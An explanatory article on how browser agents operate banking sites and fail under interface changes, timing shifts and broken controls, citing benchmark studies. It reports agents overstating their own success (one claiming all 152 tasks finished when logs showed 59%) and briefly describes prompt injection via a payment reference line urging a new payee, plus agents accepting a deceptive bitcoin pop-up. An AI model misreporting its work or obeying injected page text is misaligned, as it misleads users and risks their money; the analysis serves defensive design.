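# Browser agents on banking sites: interface changes, confirmation prompts and misread amounts

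## How a browser agent reads and operates a web page

A browser agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on websites by reading pages and operating their controls. The user states the task in ordinary language, and the agent uses the same menus, buttons and text fields that a person would. OpenAI released an early example, Operator, in January 2025, and the *Operator System Card* (2025) lists ordering groceries and buying event tickets among its everyday uses. Later systems handle far more kinds of software. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reported at the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that it works across websites, spreadsheets and desktop applications.

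Online banking is a harder setting than grocery shopping because money transferred to the wrong account may never be recovered, whereas a wrong grocery order is only an annoyance. Banks therefore require several checks before a payment, and an agent has to pass all of them.

### A rent payment, screen by screen

Suppose a tenant has logged in to a fictional bank's website and types to an agent, "Pay my landlord €1,250.00 for this month's rent." The agent then encounters four screens.

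1. A payment form has fields for the payee, the account number, the amount and a reference. The agent picks the landlord from the list of saved payees, types the amount and the reference, and presses "Continue".
2. A review page repeats these details as plain text. The agent can still go back and edit them, or press "Continue" again.
3. A small dialog headed "Confirm payment" opens on top of the review page, with the buttons "Cancel" and "Confirm". The agent clicks "Confirm". **This click is the commit action.**
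4. The bank sends a code to the tenant's phone and shows an empty field for it. Once the tenant has entered the code, the bank executes the payment and displays a receipt.

A commit action is the step that takes effect outside the browser. Up to the third screen, the agent has only filled in a draft, and closing the window would discard it. Clicking "Confirm" sends the payment order to the bank. This bank doesn't move the money until it receives the code, which leaves one more chance to stop. But the code is used to verify who is paying, and by then the agent has already set the amount and the payee. Some banks also waive the code for payees the customer has marked as trusted, so the click alone completes the payment.

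The Operator document describes a similar threshold for confirmation. OpenAI aimed for the model to ask the user before finalizing any action that affects the state of the world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email.

### The loop

The agent moves from one screen to the next by repeatedly observing the page, choosing an action and carrying it out. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how developers build agents, breaks this cycle into smaller operations. On the payment form, the agent first collects an observation, say a picture of the form with the amount field still empty. It then retrieves what its memory holds about the task, which here is the figure of €1,250.00 and a note that the payee is already in place. From these two inputs, the model proposes an action, such as clicking on the amount field. A validation step checks, for instance, whether the action has a valid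 format and whether the agent has permission to take it. Then the browser executes the action, the page changes, the agent updates its memory, and the cycle starts over.

Xu writes the proposal as a draw from a probability distribution, π(a | o, m), the probability of an action *a* given the observation *o* and the memory *m*. Because the action is a draw, two runs on identical pages can lead to different actions. The model gets information about the page only through *o*, which is already slightly old when the action happens. An agent that types an amount and does not look at the page again has no evidence of what the field now contains.

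The validation step can vary in strictness. Xu distinguishes low-risk actions, which only read information, from irreversible ones such as payments. Looking up a balance can go ahead with minimal deliberation, but an irreversible action should trigger further checks or a request for human confirmation. In the rent example, the extra scrutiny belongs just before the agent clicks "Confirm", while it can still compare the review page with the request.

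An observation can include text written by strangers. A bank's list of past transactions, for example, shows reference lines that other people typed when they sent money, and one of those lines could contain an instruction to send the rent to a new account. If the agent mistakes such text for instructions it should follow, the problem is called prompt injection. The model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as input, and has to work out which to follow. OpenAI treated prompt injection as one of three main areas of risk in Operator, along with harmful requests from users and the model's own mistakes.

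### Three ways of reading a page

The mistakes an agent can make depend a good deal on the form in which it receives the page. Developers choose from three main forms and often combine them.

The DOM (Document Object Model) is the tree of elements from which a browser builds a page. In the payment form, the amount field is one element inside a larger form element, which sits inside the body of the page. An agent can receive this tree as text, with every character exact, including parts of the page below the edge of the window. The text gives little direct indication that one box covers another, and it omits words that exist only as part of an image. It also includes many elements that are not currently visible. For example, the "Confirm payment" dialog may be in the tree from the moment the page loads but remain hidden until a script reveals it. Large pages have thousands of elements, so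 developers usually trim the tree before passing it to the model, which can remove something that matters. The text of a form field records its initial value, while the browser stores what someone has typed since then in a separate property. A plain copy of the tree can therefore show an empty amount field after the agent has filled it in.

The accessibility tree is a simplified version of the page that browsers make for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. It lists controls by role and name. A payment form might appear as a text box named "Amount" with the value "1,250.00", followed by a button named "Continue". This list is compact and describes the page much as a user would. Its quality depends on how developers built the site. If they made a button out of a generic box and gave it no role or label, the tree may list it as stray text or omit it. The tree mostly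 leaves out colour and layout, so a red warning icon without a text description adds no useful information to it.

A screenshot captures what a person would see in the browser, including charts, pop-ups and text inside images, regardless of how the site was built. It misses anything the window does not show, such as the lower half of a long form or the options in a closed menu. Text arrives as pixels, so the model has to recognise each character. OpenAI's Operator read pages this way, and it made transcription errors in the company's pre-release tests. In one test, it had to open a public record of a virus's genome and report the first 60 letters of the sequence. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never gave the right letters, because it misread or miscounted characters. With access keys and Bitcoin addresses, it almost always read the string off the screen instead of copying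 and pasting it, which introduced errors. These results date from January 2025 and concern long, random-looking strings, which international bank account numbers resemble, though they are shorter.

Researchers test agents with different mixtures of these inputs. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports that OSWorld, a widely used test in which agents carry out tasks on a real desktop operating system, supplies screenshots and, optionally, the accessibility tree. Agents can now score well with screenshots alone. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the official results, lists Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026 without the accessibility tree or the option of writing code to do the work.

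### Two ways of acting

After the model chooses an action, such as pressing "Continue", the agent has to link that action to a particular element on the page or to a pair of screen coordinates. This step is called grounding.

In the first case, the model's output identifies an element, often by a number that the surrounding software has assigned to it or by a locator, which is a stored rule for finding an element. A locator may describe a position in the DOM, such as the second button inside the third block of the page, or a role and name, such as the button named "Continue". The software finds the element and clicks on it wherever it is in the window, so the model does not have to work out where to click. The model can still choose the wrong element, because a page may contain two buttons named "Continue", and it cannot select an element that is missing from the representation.

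With coordinates, the model looks at a screenshot and returns a point, such as 912 pixels from the left and 640 from the top, and the system moves the pointer there and clicks. This works on anything visible, regardless of the underlying code, but the click goes to whatever is at that point when it lands. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites AppAgent, an earlier smartphone agent, to illustrate how an agent can choose the correct element and still fail because of a small spatial error. In the "Confirm payment" dialog, such an error could hit "Cancel", the button nearest "Confirm". A missed click on the form can be harder to notice, because typed text goes to whichever field is active. An agent that clicks the reference field by mistake will enter "1,250.00" there and leave the amount blank.

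OpenAI trained Operator to read screens and click accurately with supervised learning, in which a model imitates correct examples. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve Operator's reasoning and its handling of errors and unexpected events. Models have since become much more precise at locating where to click. The ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark tests whether a model understands where to interact with an interface, according to TechRadar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% for the model of that name, against 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model still misses about one target in fourteen, but the benchmark uses dense professional software with tiny targets, and the buttons on a bank's payment form are usually larger.

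### Scripts and programming interfaces

Software operated websites long before language models existed. In a fixed automation script, a developer writes the steps in advance, such as opening a page, typing a value and clicking a button, along with the locators used to find each element. No model examines the page while the script runs. The script repeats the same steps every time, so it is cheap to run and predictable as long as the site stays the same, but it can fail when the site changes. Epoch AI, a research group, found an example in its review of the OSWorld benchmark. One task asks for a cheap hotel on the travel site TripAdvisor, and the script that grades the answer finds elements by their exact position in the page's structure. If TripAdvisor rearranges its pages, the grading script will find nothing, and no agent can pass the task, however well it searches.

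At each step, an agent works out which element on the current page fits the action it needs to take, so it can still find the "Continue" button after the bank moves it or renames it "Next". The same flexibility means it can choose the wrong button and carry on, where a script would typically stop with an error.

A program can also bypass the website and call the bank's programming interface (API), which lets software exchange structured messages with the bank. The rent payment then becomes a request with labelled fields for the amount (1250.00), the currency (EUR), the landlord's account number and a reference, so the program can't misread a page or miss a button. An AI model that fills in the request can still enter the wrong amount, but ordinary software can compare that amount with the user's instruction before sending the request. However, the bank has to offer an API and grant the program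 access, and a developer has to write the connection for each bank. Computer use spares businesses that work, which is a large part of its appeal, as both Franzen and TechRadar noted when GPT-6 Astra came out. But the agent then has to work with pages that banks designed for people.

### How capable agents are in late 2026

Anthropic announced its latest models on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Scores published that month on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, compare several Anthropic and competitor models at computer use on OSWorld 2.1, a recent version of a harder successor to the original OSWorld test.

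| Model | Company | OSWorld 2.1, offline set, partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 87.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 79.5% |

In September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. The seven-point gap between the model's two results presumably comes from differences in the test and its settings, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in real software.

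OSWorld 2.0 consists of 108 long tasks, and Epoch AI gives the median time for a skilled person as about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, explains that each task has about 27 checkpoints on average and that an agent earns a partial score for those it satisfies. An agent can therefore collect most of the credit and still leave the job unfinished or wrong in one place. A rent payment that is correct except for the amount, for example, is of little use to a tenant. On Steel.dev's leaderboard, Simular's agent Sai reached a partial score of 73.0% but completed 28.25% of the tasks in full.

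Paying rent is a much shorter job, similar in length to the tasks in the original OSWorld, which take a median of six actions according to Epoch AI. When the benchmark appeared in April 2024, the best model tested completed about 12% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 86.0% on a pass-or-fail measure. Epoch AI also judged about a tenth of the tasks to be seriously faulty, so scores in the high eighties are probably close to the highest possible. The tasks mostly involve office programs, image editors and general browsing on a Linux machine. The newer scores come from an offline set of tasks, which excludes live websites, including those of banks.

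## Kinds of interface change and how each breaks an agent

Live websites change often enough to break most software that depends on their details. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, built automated tests from recordings of people using websites in mid-2023, choosing the longest task for each of 120 sites. All 120 tests failed when run on the live sites in late 2024. The researchers repaired every one, and about six months later 81.7% had broken again. Software testers, who call such tests brittle, have struggled with the problem for nearly two decades, and many remedies for browser agents began in their field.

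An interface change is any difference in appearance, structure, timing or sequence of steps between the page an agent expects and the page it gets. A page that loads more slowly than it did yesterday counts, even if the bank hasn't redesigned anything. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of deliberately disrupted websites, groups changes by whether they disturb what an agent perceives, how it chooses an action, or whether the action takes effect. This section separates changes on banking sites into five kinds.

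| Kind of change | What differs | Example on the bank's website |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | How the page looks | The "Continue" button turns from blue to grey |
| Page structure | The elements in the DOM and how they nest | A notice adds a new block to the payment form |
| Timing and interruptions | When things appear, move or expire | A banner loads while the agent is choosing its next click |
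| Whether an action still works | What a click or keystroke does | The payment date now has to be typed, not clicked |
| Order of steps | The sequence of screens | A new screen asks for the purpose of the payment |

One change can be of several kinds at once. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova et al., 2026) includes a train-booking site where a single setting replaces a pop-up calendar with a plain date field without changing the task. The page then looks different and has different elements, and an agent that used to click on a day has to type the date in the format the field requires. On a bank's form, an agent that typed "04/10" for 4 October into a month-first field would schedule the rent for 10 April.

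The damage also depends on how the agent acts. A DOM agent acts on elements of the DOM, a screenshot agent clicks on points in a screenshot, and other agents replay a stored routine, which is a sequence of steps saved from an earlier visit. The routine can be a fixed script or what *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) calls a skill, which an AI agent learned on an earlier task and reuses to avoid planning every step again.

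### Loud and silent failures

Selenium, a widely used browser automation tool, raises an error when it can't find the element that a locator describes, and the script stops. This is a loud failure. In a silent failure, the agent takes a wrong action that raises no error, so it carries on as if it had succeeded.

With payments, silent failures are worse than loud ones, though loud failures are a nuisance for software testers, who have to investigate each one. If the agent stops with an error on the payment form, the €1,250.00 is still in the tenant's account and the tenant knows to pay by hand. If it sends the money to the wrong payee, the tenant may find out only when the landlord asks for the rent, and by then the money may be gone. A safeguard that turns silent failures into loud ones is therefore worth having on a banking site, even if the agent completes fewer payments.

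An agent's own report is a poor guide to whether it has failed silently. Emelyanov and colleagues had their test sites log every relevant event, such as an item going into a basket, and compared the log with the agent's claim that it had finished. One combination of model and software reported finishing all 152 tasks, but according to the log it had finished only 59% of them. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, agents claimed up to 5.3 successes for every real one when the sites' rules for clicking had changed.

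Emelyanov and colleagues use the term "under-claim" for the opposite mistake, a run in which the agent meets every condition of the task but doesn't report completing it. An agent that has sent the rent but concludes that it hasn't may send it again.

### Changes in appearance

If the bank recolors its buttons or enlarges its text, the DOM usually keeps the same elements with the same names, so a DOM agent reads almost the same page. A stored routine that finds elements by locator also keeps working, but one that replays recorded screen positions can fail when the larger text moves a button.

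When a button changes, a screenshot agent has to recognise it in its new form. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 390 steps from archived web pages, using three related open models that are small by current standards. Restyling the pages and shuffling their buttons had little effect on average accuracy, but between about 9% and 22% of individual attempts had a different outcome afterwards, with roughly as many new successes as new errors. Zooming the browser out to 70% lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. Wang and colleagues infer that the models had learned absolute positions at one fixed scale.

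Larger systems also lose a little accuracy. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), a test of agents under realistic disturbances, visual changes lowered the success rate of Anthropic's computer-use agent by 6.6%. A developer can avoid part of this loss by keeping the browser's window size and zoom level constant, and by looking up buttons by role and name in the accessibility tree.

### Changes in page structure

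Suppose a bank's payment form has three blocks, for the payee, the amount and the buttons. A stored routine finds the "Continue" button with a locator that means "first button in the third block of the form". The bank then inserts a notice about holiday processing times above the payee. The amount block is now third, and it happens to contain a "Clear" button. The routine clicks that button and empties the amount field without raising an error. If the amount block had no button, the locator would have found nothing and the script would have stopped.

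A locator for a "button named Continue" uses the button's role and name, not its position, so the notice doesn't affect it. But it finds nothing if the bank changes the label to "Review payment", and it becomes ambiguous if the page gains a second button with the same name. Selenium then takes the first match in the DOM, which Zhang and colleagues found can be a duplicate that isn't visible on the screen.

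| The bank's change | "First button in the third block" | "Button named Continue" |
|---|---|---|
| New notice at the top of the form | Clicks "Clear", with no error | Works |
| "Continue" becomes "Review payment" | Works | Finds nothing and raises an error |
| Second "Continue" button higher up, outside the form | Works | May click the wrong button, with no error |

A DOM agent chooses elements from the current page, so a reworded label doesn't necessarily stop it. It has more trouble when the DOM tree contains many decoys, hidden elements and pieces of split-up text. Bai and colleagues added these to some of their test sites.

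*TimeWarp* (2026) recreates the same websites in six designs, most of them modelled on different eras of the web, while keeping the tasks and data fixed. The older designs are often easier for agents that read text because their HTML and accessibility trees are simpler. A bank's redesign could therefore look cleaner to customers and still be harder for a DOM agent. A screenshot agent doesn't see the tree, so structural changes affect it only when they alter what is on the screen.

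### Combining and repairing locators

Testers have tried to make locators last longer by using more information about each element. *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation* (Nass, Alégroth and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 40 popular home pages, including those of the banks Chase and Wells Fargo, taken one to five years apart. A locator that spelled out the full path through the DOM failed to find 79% of the 598 elements present in both versions, and the best single locator failed to find 35%.

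Five locators together lost 24% of the elements. That figure is optimistic because it counts a success whenever any of the five finds the right element, whereas a real program can't tell which locator is right and in practice takes a vote among them. Nass and colleagues' own method, Similo, lost 12%. It compares 14 properties of the old element, such as its text, position and size, with those of every candidate on the new page and picks the most similar.

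This result is less reassuring for payments because the study counts finding nothing and finding the wrong element as the same kind of miss. Unless it has a minimum score, Similo always returns an element, so its 72 misses were presumably wrong elements, which would be silent failures in a payment.

On the shopping site AliExpress, for example, the link "Home & Garden" had become "Home". In a simplified version of the calculation with four properties, the correct link scored 3.12 and "Home Improvement" scored 3.21, because its longer text shared more letters with the original. Any minimum score low enough to accept the right link would also have accepted the wrong one. Requiring a clear lead over the runner-up would have stopped the program, since the scores differed by only 0.09.

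For a commit action, it makes sense to apply a stricter rule and let the agent proceed only if several independent locators lead to the same element. After the bank adds its notice, the position locator leads to "Clear" and the name locator to "Continue", so the agent stops. It also stops when the label changes, although the position locator is still right. The tenant then loses a minute to an unnecessary interruption, but a wrong payment would be much worse.

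A broken locator can also be repaired. *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts* (2021) distinguishes this from writing a robust locator in the first place. A locator run on a changed page can normally use only its own description of the element, while a repair program can also use the old page. The program can look up which element "first button in the third block" used to select, search the new page for the closest match, and write a new locator for it. An early tool, WATER, compared properties such as an element's path, its coordinates and whether it was clickable. A later one, COLOR, also used images. To use this method, a banking agent would have to keep a copy of the payment form from an earlier visit, with the tenant's financial details removed.

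Language models can try to make a repair without the old page. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's model o3 each failed test, the error message and a labelled screenshot of the current page. It repaired 81 of 98 tests, but none of the few that had failed because of timing or pop-ups. The researchers counted a repair as successful if any of up to five suggestions got the test past the step where it had stopped. A suggestion that clicks the wrong button without causing an error could pass that check, so a person should review a repaired locator before an agent uses it to send money.

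### Timing and interruptions

A banner can appear in a fraction of a second, so a page can change while the model is still working out what to do. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Wenpeng Xu (2026) timed an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. An average of 6.51 seconds passed between the screenshot and the resulting action, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

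Suppose the screenshot of the tenant's payment form shows "Continue" 412 pixels from the top of the window and a checkbox labelled "Make this a standing order" at 356. The model outputs a click at y = 412. Before the click is carried out, a maintenance banner 56 pixels high loads at the top and pushes the whole form down. "Continue" is now at 468 and the checkbox is at 412, so the click ticks the checkbox instead.

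The next screenshot shows the same form and no error, so the agent will probably conclude that its click missed "Continue" and try again. This time it hits the button, and the single rent payment goes to the review page as a monthly one. If that page lists the standing order, the agent could still catch the mistake by reading closely.

A DOM agent would have avoided this, because its click is tied to the "Continue" element and follows it down the page. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed between observation and action. The seven that clicked on coordinates went wrong in every case involving an overlay or a layout shift, while the three that acted on elements went wrong in none. One of the seven, Midscene, also reads the page's structure but still clicks on coordinates, so how an agent acts seems to matter more here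 than how it reads the page. If the intended element has disappeared, an action tied to it usually fails with an error instead of hitting something else.

Acting on elements did not help when the information on the page changed. In one test, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided, and the "Buy" button stayed where it was. All ten agents failed in cases of this type. Jiang and colleagues describe the problem with a function Bind(*a*, *s*), the element or value that an action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. An agent is at risk if the page changes between the moment of checking, *c*, and the moment of use, *u*, such that

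Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>c</sub>) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>).

In the banner example, the action applies to a different element, and in the ticket example, it applies to a different price. On a bank's website, the value that changes could be an exchange rate, a fee or the account balance. A one-time password can also expire before the agent submits it, which happened with all ten agents. An agent that keeps retrying could lock the customer out of the account.

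Stored routines have a different timing problem because they often act before the page is ready. Zhang and colleagues describe a script on the travel site Agoda that sets the ages of two children from two drop-down menus. After choosing the first child's age, the script looks for "7 years old" for the second child and may find that option in the first menu, which is about to close. The option no longer exists when the script tries to click it, which causes an error. Testers usually handle such cases by making the script wait until an element is visible and ready, but Zhang and colleagues had already built waits into their tests. An unexpected pop-up can also block a routine. Chen and colleagues point out that repairing the stored steps in advance does not help, because the obstacle depends on what happens during that visit.

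The most direct remedy is to check the page again immediately before each action. Jiang and colleagues use two built-in browser functions that run while the model chooses its next action. One records changes to elements and text, and the other records changes in their size. Just before the click, the software checks the record, and if it contains any changes, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortened the period in which a change could go unnoticed from around 10 seconds to about 0.13 seconds and prevented the failure in all 14 test cases, each run ten times. It added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Instructing the model to watch for page updates made no measurable difference, since the model still chose its action from an old observation.

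Such a monitor can raise false alarms. Many pages refresh their advertisements constantly, and a bank's session timer that counts down every second would presumably trigger it at every step. Limiting the check to the payee, the amount, the date and the button would avoid most of these false alarms, but the developer has to decide in advance which parts of the page matter. The page could still change in the short time between the check and the click, because browsers offer no way to freeze it.

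### Actions that no longer work

Sometimes the agent clicks the right button, but the click doesn't have its usual effect. Bai and colleagues created an extreme version of this by changing selected controls so that a single click only highlighted them and it took a double click to activate them. In another version of their sites, clicks and typed text failed at random.

How the agent reads the page makes little difference here. A DOM agent finds the correct element and a screenshot agent finds the correct point, but both need to check the result to learn that nothing has happened. A stored routine moves on to the next step without checking, unless its developer has added a check. It may then fail with an error because the expected screen never opened. If the skipped step was optional, such as entering a payment reference, the routine can run to the end and send the landlord €1,250.00 without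 a reference.

Agents that do look at the result of an action often repeat it. When the StressWeb tests required a double click and the page didn't say so, agents repeated at least one action exactly in 96% of runs, and the longest series had 92 identical actions in a row. Agents also repeated actions exactly in 58% of runs on the undisturbed sites. Repeating a click is harmless when a menu fails to open, but riskier with "Confirm". A slow page and a dead button look the same for a few seconds, and a second click could send a second payment if the bank has no protection against duplicates.

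A limit on identical actions is an easy safeguard, and for a commit action the limit should be one. The agent should then check whether the first click worked, for example by looking at the list of recent payments. For ordinary steps, Chen and colleagues tested a method that proposes a few possible actions and checks which of them the current page allows before choosing one. With the same set of learned skills, the method raised average success from 37.9% to 41.3%. This gain is modest, and checking that an action is possible doesn't establish that the user wants it.

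### Changes in the order of steps

Suppose the bank adds a screen between the payment form and the review page that offers instant transfer for a €1 fee, with "Continue" to accept and "Skip" to decline. A stored routine that used to press "Continue" on the review page now presses it on the new screen and accepts the fee without raising an error. It then looks for "Confirm" while still on the review page and stops with an error. Because this error appears one screen after the fee was accepted, someone who repairs only the step that raised it will miss the fee.

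Zhang and colleagues found outdated sequences of steps in 30 of their 120 tests and poorly chosen locators in 99. DOM and screenshot agents usually cope better than a script with changed steps, because they read the new screen before acting. But they may answer a question the tenant never considered, such as what the payment is for or whether to pay for a faster transfer.

A missing step can be more dangerous than an additional one. If the bank removes the "Confirm payment" dialog, clicking "Continue" on the review page sends the payment. An agent that saves its final check for the dialog will then send the payment before making the check. This can happen to all three types of agent. Developers should therefore have the agent identify the step that sends the payment from the current page's description of what will happen next, rather than from a button's label or its place in a remembered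 sequence.

When a screen doesn't match any the agent expects, the safest response is to stop and ask the tenant, but it is hard to decide what counts as unfamiliar. Nass and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their similarity score, where a high threshold rejects correct matches and a low one accepts wrong ones. A banking agent can use a low threshold for looking up a balance and a high one for anything between the payment form and the receipt.

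### Do screenshot agents adapt as people do?

Screenshot agents should cope when a bank only changes its colours because, like people, they look at the page and not at its code. The same argument is commonly made for redesigns in general, but it is weaker for other changes because looking at the page is only part of what people do to cope with them.

It assumes that a screenshot shows what a person would use. This is mostly true, and an agent can scroll to see the rest of a form, as a person would.

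The argument also depends on the model recognising controls by their purpose, and the evidence for this is mixed. The models tested by Wang and colleagues coped well, as a person would, when buttons changed style and order. But their accuracy fell by 27 to 56 percentage points when an instruction described a target by its position relative to something else, such as "the button above Email", instead of naming it. Wang and colleagues also describe models confusing a spreadsheet's formula bar with the browser's search bar, since both are white rectangles near the top of the screen. The amount and reference fields on a payment form are also white rectangles, so a model might confuse them too. However, these were small models that scored between 28% and 50% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, so current systems probably make fewer such mistakes.

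People watch the page while they move the mouse, so if a banner pushes the "Continue" button down, they see it and adjust. Most screenshot agents work from a still image that is several seconds old, so even a model that recognised every button perfectly would have ticked the standing-order box. Faster responses and a second look before clicking solve this problem.

Finally, people change their approach when something doesn't work. Bai and colleagues recruited computer science students, who completed every task on the altered sites. When some buttons secretly required a double click, the students needed an average of 7.7 steps, up from 7.0. The agents, which received the page's code as well as screenshots, passed only about half as many checkpoints as on the normal sites. They did little better when a message on the page explained the new rule. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude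 Opus 4.5, are several generations old, and newer ones may well recover more often. But the agents mostly failed to use the explanation they were given, which is a different problem from being unable to see the page.

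## How much success rates fall when pages change

Researchers measure the effect of an interface change by giving an agent the same task on a normal page and an altered one, then comparing the success rates. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% has lost 20 percentage points, a relative loss of 25%. Relative loss helps when comparing strong and weak agents, but it can make a small change look dramatic if the agent rarely succeeded on the normal page.

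Five sets of experiments from 2025 and 2026 follow this design. Examples from StressWeb (Bai and colleagues), SkillShift-Bench (Chen and colleagues) and *RealGUINoise* appear above. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) takes three existing benchmarks and puts a program between the agent and the websites. The program can delay a page or replace it with an error message. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disturbs the desktop tasks of OSWorld in nine everyday ways, such as dropping the network connection or simulating an accidental mouse click.

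| Benchmark | Where the agents worked | Tasks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| StressWeb, Bai and colleagues | Ten websites built for the test | 149 | Eight, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| SkillShift-Bench, Chen and colleagues | GitLab, Magento and WordPress | 355 | GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| WAREX, Kara and colleagues | Replica and live websites from WebArena, REAL and WebVoyager | 1,415 | Mainly GPT-4o |
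| AgentHijack, Sun and colleagues | Programs on a desktop computer | 369 | Nine, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
| *RealGUINoise* | Copies of websites, and Android apps | 207 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

WebRSSBench, a 2025 benchmark, also recolours pages and rearranges their layout. But it tests models with questions about web pages instead of having them carry out tasks, so it gives no comparable success rate.

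The five studies also count success differently. Bai and colleagues report the share of checkpoints an agent passes, so an agent could score 50% without finishing any task. *RealGUINoise* uses Pass@3, which counts a task as done if at least one of three attempts succeeds. This measure is lenient for a payment, which the tenant wants to make once. The best agent in that study scored 71.4% under disturbance. If its three attempts at each task were independent, its single-attempt success rate was between 34% and 71%, depending on how much the tasks differed in difficulty.

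### Which disturbances cost most

Bai and colleagues tested six disturbances on the same sites and tasks, so their effects on success rates are easy to compare. The figures are averages over the eight models.

| Condition | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| Normal site | 54% |
| Decoys and clutter in the DOM | 50% |
| Clicks and typed text fail at random | 46% |
| Text resized, elements rotated or moved | 46% |
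| Pop-ups interrupt the task | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, without explanation | 26% |

Agents' success rates fell least when only the page's appearance or structure changed, and most when a familiar action stopped working. *RealGUINoise* found something similar with newer models and 42 kinds of disturbance. On average, agents lost 16.0% of their successes when the page's appearance changed, 23.1% when it responded differently to clicks, 26.7% when content was misleading or contradictory, and 35.3% when there were delays or interruptions. The effects of individual disturbances varied widely. Some blurred or washed-out pages made almost no difference, while an incoming phone call on the Android device made agents fail every task they had previously completed.

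Unlike most changes in appearance, a change in screen resolution can sharply lower success rates. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained specifically to operate computers, was the best of the nine that Sun and colleagues tested. It completed 24.2% of the tasks on an undisturbed desktop but only 11.7% after the resolution changed. With subtitles or stray marks on the screen, it still completed 22.8% and 23.3%, respectively. The likely reason is that the model clicks on coordinates, and a new resolution moves every target at once.

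Pop-ups lowered the same model's success rate to 10.3%, and a login prompt lowered it to 10.5%. Losing the network connection lowered it by only about two percentage points, presumably because many of the desktop tasks don't need one. Its success rate averaged 18.1% across all nine disturbances. The paper's average of 18.7% is higher because it includes the undisturbed runs.

On websites, a failed connection is far more serious. Kara and colleagues made pages either load ten seconds late and then show an error, or return a server error message. Refreshing the page would have fixed either problem. They also repeated the tests with an instruction telling the agent to refresh after a temporary error.

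| Benchmark | No fault | Server error | Network error | Network error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

The instruction almost fully restored success on WebVoyager and recovered some of it on WebArena. It did not help on REAL, where success fell from 4.5% to 3.6%, a difference of one task. Each benchmark came with its own agent software, which may explain much of this variation. For example, the WebVoyager agent goes to Google when it meets an error, which helps when a single website fails but not when the whole connection appears to be down.

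In another of their tests, parts of a page's code arrived late and left images or buttons broken. Agents built on the automation tool Playwright did noticeably worse once the delay passed five seconds, while those built on Selenium handled delays of up to 30 seconds.

Kara and colleagues found that agents generally closed harmless pop-ups without trouble, but GPT-4o clicked "accept" on a deceptive one offering free bitcoin in 109 of 112 tasks. The most careful of the three models tested clicked it in 97. Some agents then tried to complete the original task on the unrelated website that opened. A bank's own pop-ups advertise loans and accounts with a large button to accept, though they are unlikely to lead to a fake site.

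### What a new version of a site costs

Most of these disturbances are faults or obstacles, but Chen and colleagues tested something closer to a real redesign. They installed pairs of real versions or visual themes of GitLab (software development), Magento (online shops) and WordPress (publishing). Four kinds of agent learned reusable routines on the first of each pair and then attempted the same tasks on the second. The researchers made sure every task was still possible and the success criteria had not changed.

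Average success fell from 46.4% on the original version of the sites to 35.5% on the new one, a relative drop of nearly a quarter. Dialogs that blocked the page lowered success more than the new version did, to 22.0% on the original sites and 15.4% on the new ones. Changing the layout and element names of the original version lowered success by only about five percentage points.

Two of the agents rarely used their stored routines, one about once in every six tasks and the other about once in eleven. Most of their drop in success must therefore have come from how they worked through the new pages step by step, rather than from broken routines.

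SkillWeaver, the agent that used its routines most, had the largest fall in success rate, from 35.1% to 17.8%. Only about 2% of its calls to a routine on the new version failed with an error. This is consistent with silent failures, although the study doesn't trace the cause.

### Whether stronger models lose less

In the StressWeb results, doing better on normal sites did not make a model more resistant to disturbances. Averaged over the six disturbed versions, the eight models kept between about 71% and 81% of their original scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, kept the largest share, falling from 43.0% to 34.6%, while GPT-5.2 kept the smallest, falling from 55.5% to 39.4%. o4-mini had the best scores overall, with 61.4% on the normal sites and 48.2% on the disturbed versions, though it is older and smaller than some of the other models.

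Stronger models were somewhat better at using an explanation of a change. When the page stated that some buttons needed a double click, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed about ten percentage points more checkpoints than without the message, while GLM-4.6V gained almost nothing. A bank that explains a change on the page may therefore help some agents.

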